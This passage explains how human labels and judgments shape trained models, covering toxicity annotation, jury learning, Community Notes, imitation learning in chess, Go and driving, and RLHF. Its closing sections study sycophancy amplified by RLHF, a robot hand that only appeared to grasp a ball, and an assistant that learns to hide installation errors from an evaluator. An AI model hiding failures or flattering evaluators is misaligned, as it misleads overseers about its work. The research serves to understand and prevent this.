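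Although these questions had agreed answers, the models still learned the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on data from annotators who contributed nothing to the training set. For toxicity labels, this would catch a model that had learned one annotator's quirks, but it would miss a misreading that new annotators from the same pool would share.

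### Asking about facts and asking about rules

The question annotators answer is another source of error. A company might ask them whether a comment contains obscene language, then have software apply a rule against obscene comments. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly if the comment breaks the rule.

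Researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers used 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a person reported at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the rule. Another 20 people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

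People asked whether an item broke a rule said yes less often than people asked whether it had the features the rule banned. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Counting differences in either direction, the two groups' figures for an item differed by about 20 points for meals and dogs and 10 for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments, so the effect was weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation.

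Some of the gap could come from combining three answers. If people report an absent feature by accident 5% of the time, about 14% will report at least one of three absent features. But people judging the rule were also less likely to say that a feature was present for 11 of the 12 individual features. Telling the first group what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes suited an office, didn't remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging a rule give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, can harm someone.

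They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items against people's direct verdicts on the rule. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly called more items violations. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the forum comments, switching to a larger model raised accuracy by about 2 points, while keeping the small model and training it on direct verdicts raised it by about 5.5. However, results in this setting varied a lot between training runs.

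Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers routinely use labels this way, and they give Perspective as an example. In that case, an annotator can correctly label a comment as rude, and the model will still be too harsh when a platform uses it to decide what to delete.

### Whether disagreement is error

On one view, disagreement between annotators is mostly error. A platform's rule has an intended meaning, and annotators who are careless or don't know the dialect misapply it. The solution would then be to give annotators more context and better training. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research that found similar biases in experts and crowd workers and argued for improving how annotators learn the task. The dialect experiment supports this view, since a little information changed many of the annotators' answers.

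On the other view, much of the disagreement is about whose norms apply. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis in which, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed when a comment was classified as toxic, even after allowing for careless labels. They argue that people will go on disagreeing about what counts as harassment however clear the instructions are, so building any classifier means choosing whose judgments it follows. Taking a majority vote hides that choice. A toxicity classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 against majority labels scored 0.73 when the evaluation also counted people outside the majority.

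Each view can be right about some disagreements, and an experiment can sometimes show which one applies. If annotators change their answers when they learn what a phrase means, their earlier answers were mistakes. If they understand the phrase equally well and still disagree, better training may only teach some of them to give the company's answer instead of their own. Whether that is an improvement depends on the question. An annotator can be wrong about whether a post breaks a company's written policy, as the company means it. But if the company asks whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, annotators' own reactions are part of the evidence, and so is who is in the discussion.

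### Estimating each annotator's error rate

The classic statistical method for combining annotators' labels assumes that every item has one true answer. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of those answers, using only how people's labels agree. For toxicity labels, the method works like this:

1. Guess the truth for each post from the majority vote.
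2. Treating those guesses as correct, estimate how often each annotator flags toxic posts and how often they flag innocent ones.
3. Work out the probability that each post is toxic again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This can overrule a majority. Suppose half of all posts are toxic, and the method estimates that Ann is right 90% of the time and Bob and Cal are each right 60% of the time. Bob and Cal call a post toxic, and Ann calls it innocent. The odds that it is toxic are (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.25, or a probability of 20%, so the method labels the post innocent.

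The calculation multiplies the annotators' odds on the assumption that they make mistakes independently, and a shared misreading breaks that assumption. Suppose five annotators label 100 posts, of which 50 are toxic, 30 are plainly innocent, and 20 are innocent but in a dialect that only the fifth annotator knows. The other four call those 20 toxic, and all five label the rest correctly. The majority vote therefore labels 70 posts toxic. In step 2, the four annotators get error rates of zero, while the fifth appears to miss 20 of the 70 posts labeled toxic, or 29%. In step 3, the fifth annotator's vote loses weight, and the 20 wrong labels remain.

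So the method gives its worst rating to the only annotator who made no mistakes. Adding annotators from the same pool wouldn't help, for the same reason that three moderators who all misread the slang word would look faultless.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues drop the assumption of one true answer. Their method, jury learning, predicts what each annotator would say and leaves the developer to decide whose answers count:

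1. Collect labels together with facts about the annotators, such as their race, gender and politics. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.
2. Train a model to predict the rating that a given annotator would give a new comment, based on its text, the annotator's groups and the annotator's own past ratings.
3. Specify a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black.
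4. Draw annotators at random to fill those seats, predict each one's rating and take the average. Repeat this with many juries and use the median result.

The choice of jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 70% of one group and 20% of another would call a comment toxic. If the first group supplied three-quarters of the annotators, 57.5% of all annotators would call it toxic, and a majority vote would probably remove it. On a jury with equal numbers from each group, the expected share is 45%, and the comment would probably stay up.

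Jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points on the five-step scale, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. For Black annotators, its error was 0.65, compared with 1.12 for the standard classifier. A version given only annotators' group memberships would treat all Black women, for example, as having the same opinion. Its overall error was 0.81, so much of jury learning's improvement came from learning about individuals.

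Gordon and colleagues also asked volunteer moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord to choose juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that of the original annotators, who were 74% white. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

A jury can include people who know a dialect, and reweighting annotators who don't know it can't supply that knowledge. But the predictions still come from past labels, and taking the median of many juries removes only mistakes that vary from juror to juror. Someone also has to choose the jury, and a platform that wanted to allow abuse of some group could choose jurors who don't mind it. The model would predict those jurors' views just as accurately.

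### Rewarding agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), doesn't need anyone to choose the raters by group. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Notes aren't toxicity labels, but the raters' politics colour their judgments in much the same way. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict the rating that user u gives note n as

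rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

- μ is the overall level of ratings.
- i<sub>u</sub> is how generous this rater is.
- i<sub>n</sub> is how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else.
- f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

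A program finds the values that best fit all the ratings at once. It has no data on anyone's politics, so it infers the viewpoints from who agrees with whom. To discourage large values, it adds a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each of the first three terms and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. The system then uses only i<sub>n</sub>. The 2022 version published a note if this term was at least 0.40.

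Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (i<sub>u</sub> = 0), left-wing raters are at −1, and right-wing raters are at +1.

| Note | Ratings | Average rating | f<sub>n</sub> | i<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 8 left-wing raters say helpful, both right-wing raters say not helpful | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 4 of 5 on each side say helpful, the others not helpful | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
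| C | All 10 raters are left-wing and say helpful | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.12 |

For note A, the formula has to give 0.3 + i<sub>n</sub> − f<sub>n</sub> = 1 on the left and 0.3 + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>n</sub> = 0 on the right, so i<sub>n</sub> is 0.2 and f<sub>n</sub> is −0.5. Note B has the same average rating, but viewpoint explains none of it, and only note B passes 0.40. The penalty hardly matters for these two notes. For note C, the only requirement is that i<sub>n</sub> − f<sub>n</sub> = 0.7, which many pairs of values satisfy. Because the penalty on i<sub>n</sub> is five times as heavy, the solution with the smallest total penalty makes the viewpoint term five times as large as the note term, so praise from only one side raises the note term very little.

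Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed random users misleading tweets with and without notes. Notes chosen by formulas of this type made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. However, Twitter used that survey to choose among candidate formulas, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. A later survey of the chosen formula found a reduction of about 26%. Both surveys measured whether notes persuaded people, not whether the notes were correct.

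The formula can discount only the disagreements that its viewpoint factor represents. If left-wing and right-wing raters misread a dialect in the same way, their mistake becomes part of i<sub>n</sub>. The 2022 version also dropped raters who matched the provisional verdict on fewer than 66% of the notes used to check them, so raters who were right but in the minority could lose their votes, as the fifth annotator did.

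Raters also divide on more than politics. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second viewpoint factor clearly improved predictions of held-out ratings, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided raters least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second factor wouldn't lead X to publish more of these notes under its present rule, because their i<sub>n</sub> would stay low. X would have to decide which divides a note must bridge, which is again a choice about whose agreement matters.

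### Having the model read the policy

All three methods start from what people said about past items. A company can instead write down what it wants and have a language model apply the text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two models for this purpose in October 2025, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes how they work:

1. The platform writes a policy that defines what it bans.
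2. A developer gives the model the policy together with a post.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label.
4. To change the rule, the platform edits the policy, without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

A platform could then address the dialect problem with one sentence stating that reclaimed words between friends are allowed. With a classifier trained on past calls, the platform would have to find and relabel thousands of posts.

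OpenAI's larger open-weight safety model was right 46.3% of the time on the company's own test of several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The scores look low partly because an item counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. General-purpose models have improved much since then, and platforms can use them in the same way. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares giving models a written policy with giving them examples, using the rules of the social network Bluesky and models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

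OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a policy-reading model on some complex risks. Reading a policy for every post is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and has a policy-reading model review only that. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. The written reasoning helps a moderator check a verdict, but it isn't fully reliable, since OpenAI lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the problems it observed.

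Human judgments also influence these models through training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the internal tool behind them on policy-labelling tasks, with rewards for consistent judgments. No policy settles every case, and where one says "harassment" without further detail, the model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere about how people use the word. The model may also be stricter than people. Checking a post against a list of banned features is close to what Balagopalan and colleagues' first group did, and that procedure found more violations than people did when they judged directly whether the rule had been broken.

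A platform that wants to check whether the model applies its policy correctly needs test posts with reliable answers. As in the audit of the slang posts, the people who write those answers need to know the dialect. They also need to know what the platform meant by its policy. Where the policy is ambiguous, the platform has to choose an interpretation before it can score the model.

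## Go, chess and driving models trained on human behaviour

A program that plays chess or drives a car has to act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a toxicity classifier is finished once it has labelled a comment. Developers often build chess and driving programs by imitation learning, in which a model learns to choose the action that a person chose in the same situation. The recorded action is the label, and the decision-makers are players or drivers.

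Board games allow an unusually clean test of this method because the quality of a move depends on the rules, not on how many people choose it. Researchers can therefore measure how well a model predicts human moves separately from how well it plays.

### Predicting Go players and beating them

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. One of its networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Self-play adjusted the network "towards the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy" (Silver, 2016).

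DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games at all. It starts by playing at random and improves through a loop:

1. For each position, a network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these numbers to explore 1,600 continuations, and it usually settles on a stronger move than the network alone would.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
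4. Training adjusts the network to prefer the moves that the search chose and to predict the winner. The next games use the improved network.

For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on amateur games, then tested both networks on games between professionals (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
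|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting the winner (0 is perfect) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting moves but worse at playing. The self-play network beat it within the first 24 hours of training. According to one sentence in the article, the human-trained network also predicted winners better, but the article's table shows the opposite. The comparison on predicting winners is a little uneven, because training on human games gave that task only a hundredth of the weight given to predicting moves.

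AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose previously unknown variations more often. A network trained to predict professionals' moves would score worse for choosing those variations, however good they were.

Starting from human games doesn't seem to have helped in the long run. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against it. AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not be the whole reason it lost.

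Unlike a bail court, a Go program can try any move and see what happens, so self-play avoids the problem of selective labels.

### Chess models that predict mistakes

For some purposes, such as teaching, a program that predicts how people play is more useful than one that beats them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess models built to predict human moves. The models use the same type of network as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play chess program, but were trained on games from the website Lichess, where the average player has a rating of about 1500. Each model was trained on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900.

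The test used about 500,000 positions per band and included two strong chess engines alongside the models. Stockfish searches ahead using rules that experts helped to write, and Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero.

| Program | Best accuracy at predicting human moves |
|---|---|
| Maia, depending on the model | 50.8% to 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, strongest version tested | 41.1% |

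Each Maia model best predicted the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. Chess sites make Stockfish easier to beat by limiting how far ahead it looks, but the strongest versions generally predicted even weak players' moves better than the limited ones did. Adding a search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although engines get their strength from searching ahead.

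Maia also predicted blunders, or serious mistakes, better than Leela did. Maia always predicts the move it rates most likely, so it can match a blunder only when it rates that blunder more likely than any other move. At least some blunders are therefore systematic errors that a model can learn.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this more directly with a separate network that predicted whether a player was about to blunder, meaning make a move that lowered their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test moves were blunders, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The network was 67.7% accurate from the position alone, and 71.7% accurate when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For common positions, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players had blundered there. Mistakes in chess thus depend partly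 on the position and partly on other factors.

### Models that outplay the people they copy

A model trained to copy people can outperform them if many of their mistakes are random, as in judgmental bootstrapping. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with chess models trained only on weak players' games. The training data were written lists of moves, without a board or the rules.

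Such a model gives every possible next move a probability. Before picking a move, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players did. Its average result is the average of theirs, which can't be better than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example.

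At lower temperatures, the model plays the most popular move more often. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, 30% make one mistake and 30% make another. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.1, it plays the best move about 90% of the time, and close to zero it does so almost always, as if all the players had voted on each move.

The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. Suppose that 50% of players fall into the same trap, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else. At a temperature of 0.1, the model falls into the trap about 90% of the time. The model of the moderators went wrong in the same way when it flagged every post with the slang word.

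Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that voting removes many of the blunders.

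The model trained on players up to 1500 did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. They support this with the finding that players' choices varied less in the data that included stronger players. This evidence is fairly weak, because they could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, and because measuring variety doesn't show whether mistakes are random or shared. A simpler possible explanation is that the models reached the limit of what a fairly small network can do without seeing the board, since none of the three got far beyond 1500.

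Zhang and colleagues don't take their result as evidence that imitation produces new ideas. A vote can only produce a move that some of the players already make.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, because chess players' errors are hard to control. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The 20 or so experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives. At a temperature of 1, though, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

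Real non-experts often share misconceptions, but Abreu and colleagues point out that even without any vote, a model can do better than any one person if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer's rates are the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in their writing is also right 60% of the time. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer writes 90% of the cryptography text, the model is right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3).

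In the experiments, this kind of specialisation gave almost perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew a tenth of the facts or less. However, the simulated experts' errors still seem to have been random replacements, so the result doesn't show how well specialisation would overcome a popular myth.

The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first of two linked facts and another knew the second. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. So a model can sometimes combine facts from different experts instead of only repeating the majority answer.

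### Good moves inside a model of weak players

A model that plays badly because it copies weak players may still contain what it needs to play well. Maia-2, a later version of Maia, is a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. The newest version, Maia-3, comes from *Chessformer* (2026), and *Matilda* (2026) describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) explains how Maia-3's rating input works. The network has learned one list of numbers for weak play and another for strong play, and mixes them according to the rating. At 1500, for example, the mix is 70% of the weak list and 30% of the strong one. Nothing else in the network changes with the rating.

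Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and plays the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal numbers. The probes' accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating setting. Even when Maia-2 failed to respond to a threat, its internal numbers still encoded the threat.

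Next, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal numbers into a move, to give the best move instead of the move a human would play. On new positions of the same kind, with the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only the highest rating setting. The information needed for the better move was therefore available at the low setting, but Maia-2 had learned to play the blunder because weak players do.

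The 82.8% figure applies only to positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating. Jiao and colleagues also trained a separate last layer for each type of position, but at most ratings these layers did worse than the original on other types. The 172 facts describe the current board, so the study doesn't test longer plans. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way.

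### Learning to brake because the brake light is on

A driving model trained to copy people can fail even when those people drove perfectly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road.

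Suppose a driver brakes five times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 30 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" misses the first frame of each stop and brakes for one frame too long at the end. That makes 10 errors in 1,000 frames, or 99% accuracy. But when the model drives, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so a model that follows this rule never starts braking.

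Tests on held-back recordings can't reveal this, because the human was driving in those too. De Haan and colleagues point to results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two models to drive in a realistic video game and gave one of them the car's recent path as an additional input.

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the human driver (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
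| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

With the extra information, the model predicted the driver more accurately but drove worse on all three measures, although the collision figures varied a lot. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler tasks when they added the previous action to the model's input. In the video game Pong, for example, the model with this input predicted the expert more accurately but scored fewer points.

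*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) deals with a related failure called the inertia problem. In recordings, a car that is stopped in one frame is usually stopped in the next. A model can learn to stay stopped because the car is already stopped, and then fail to move off when the road is clear.

### When the expert knows something the model cannot see

So far, the model could have seen the pedestrian but relied on the brake light instead. Sometimes, though, the driver sees a danger that the camera misses. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treat the hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. The light is good evidence of a hazard while a person is driving, but once the model is driving, it shows only whether the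 model has just braked.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time. A model that copies the expert without knowing where the prize is also opens each box half the time, but it wins only half of its games. Worse, after opening a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every box the expert opened in the records contained one.

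This mistake can grow when the model acts many times. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. Before the pull, each arm had a 20% chance of being the best one. The loss counts against arm 3, so its chance should fall:

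0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 8%

But a model trained to predict the expert's records treats the pull itself as evidence too, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

The losing pull has raised the probability the model assigns to arm 3. Each further loss doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm, so the model can keep pulling it indefinitely. In the three runs Ortega and colleagues show, the model settled on a wrong arm twice. When they removed the model's own pulls from the evidence and kept only the wins and losses, it found the best arm in all three.

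In causal terms, the model should treat its own past actions as interventions, which give evidence about the world only through their effects. The expert's actions are also evidence in themselves, because they depend on what the expert knows. The same problem occurs in language models, because the text they have already written becomes input for the next word. If a model's output includes a guess that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the model may then treat that sentence as evidence about the menu.

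Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the model's observations reveal what the expert knew. A driver may notice a hazard a moment before it is visible on camera, but if it soon appears there, the model doesn't have to infer the hazard from its own braking.

### What interaction can repair

If a model can see everything it needs but relies on the wrong input, a modest amount of practice can correct this. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with many different subsets of its inputs hidden. They then tested different subsets on the task and kept the one that scored highest. In two simulated control tasks, this method correctly discarded the previous action as an input after a few dozen attempts.

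Another option is to ask the expert. In a method called DAgger, the model acts and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. A model that brakes only when the light is on would soon reach a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert would say to brake. De Haan and colleagues reduced the number of questions by asking only about situations where versions of their network produced different actions. This worked in the two control tasks but not in the video games, where practising for a score worked better. They suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well the model plays. They added the misleading inputs themselves, so their experiments don't show that the method would work on real roads.

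Ortega and colleagues show that when the expert has hidden information, the model needs the expert's answers, however much data it has. During training, the model pulls an arm, and the expert, who knows the best one, says which arm they would pull next. The expert's answer doesn't depend on what the model pulled, so over many games the model learns that its own choices are not evidence about which arm is best.

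Recordings can't replace these answers. If the model pulls arm 3 where the recorded expert pulled arm 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert did pull arm 3 doesn't help either, because a different arm may have been best in that game. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

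Even a patient expert can't teach the model to do things that only an uninformed player needs to do. Suppose the prize in the box game is worth 10 points, the frog is worth nothing, and players can give up one point to look inside a box first. The expert never looks, because they already know where the prize is. A model trained on the expert's answers won't look either, and it will earn 5 points per game on average. A model that learns from its own score can learn to look first, which earns 9 points per game.

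A model can learn from a score only if the score measures the right thing and the model can make mistakes safely. Go meets both conditions. For a driving model, developers have to decide how to weigh speed against comfort and risk, and they can't let the model learn by trial and error around real pedestrians.

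## Preference labels and language models trained on human feedback

A Go program can learn from who won the game, but no rule determines whether a chatbot's advice was good, so developers usually rely on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask evaluators to compare the chatbot's answers, train a second model to predict which answer an evaluator will prefer, and use its predictions to score the chatbot's answers during training.

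The evaluators' choices are labels, like moderators' verdicts, and can contain the same random and systematic errors. A company that trains a moderation model only wants to predict the verdicts, but in RLHF, developers also train the chatbot to produce the answers evaluators are predicted to prefer, including those they would prefer by mistake.

### How RLHF works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that agents could learn complex tasks in video games and simulated robotics from human preferences. One task was a backflip, which people can recognise but would struggle to define in code. Evaluators watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a new behaviour.

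For a chatbot, the method works like this:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned from a large body of text and then from example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and an evaluator chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number r.
4. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

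The reward model predicts a choice between answers a and b from the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a larger gap moves the prediction further from 50%. Chess ratings work the same way. Developers fit the scores by minimizing log loss, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a pair approaches the share of evaluators who chose option a.

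In step 4, developers look for the model with the highest value of

average r − β × average of ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The second average is the drift from the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty on that drift. Without the penalty, the model could end up writing strange text that happens to get a high score.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This assumption accounts for random errors, but not for a mistake that most evaluators make about the same kind of answer.

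### What optimisation does to the evaluators' errors

Suppose a chatbot can give a correct but hesitant answer or a wrong but confident one, and 70% of evaluators prefer the wrong one. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

In the best solution to step 4, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e<sup>r/β</sup>. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e<sup>0.85/0.2</sup>, or about 70. The chatbot then gives the wrong answer 98.6% of the time.

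With β = 1, the chatbot would give the wrong answer 70% of the time, matching the share of evaluators who preferred it. Lowering β makes the chatbot give the more popular answer more often, just as lowering the temperature made the chess models play the most popular move more often. If 70% of evaluators had preferred the correct answer, the same training would have made the chatbot right 98.6% of the time. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the wrong answer once in a thousand tries, the trained chatbot would still give it only about 6% of the time.

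A real chatbot chooses among a huge number of possible answers, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that evaluators mistake for a strength, so the reward model scores such answers above all others. An audit of randomly chosen answers would find the flaw in only 1% of them. But if a developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), 63% of the answers kept will have the flaw. The reward model learns the evaluators' error by predicting their choices, and optimising for its score then makes flawed answers more common.

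Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, which stopped the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This works when the reward model incorrectly predicts what evaluators want, because they will reject the new behaviour when they see it, but it doesn't work when the evaluators themselves are wrong.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early case, which they credit to a 2017 article by Amodei and colleagues. A program was being trained to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have repeated the mistake, but a second camera would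 probably have exposed it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of cases where the evaluator sees only part of what happened. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and compares results based on that belief. Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then trains the model to maximise how good its work looks to the evaluator.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log, and the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, using made-up values, that a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −8 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried.

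| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Doesn't try | 0.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors. An evaluator who thought the chance of a hidden error was above 62.5% would prefer the assistant that shows its errors, so more suspicion from evaluators would help here.

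Too much suspicion can also do harm. Lang and colleagues call the hiding of errors "deceptive inflation" and the opposite fault "overjustification", in which the model gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate its performance. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. They prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator isn't actually the best, a model trained this way must show at least one of the two faults.

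If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could adjust for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with artificial evaluators. Ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs did so in three simulations, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

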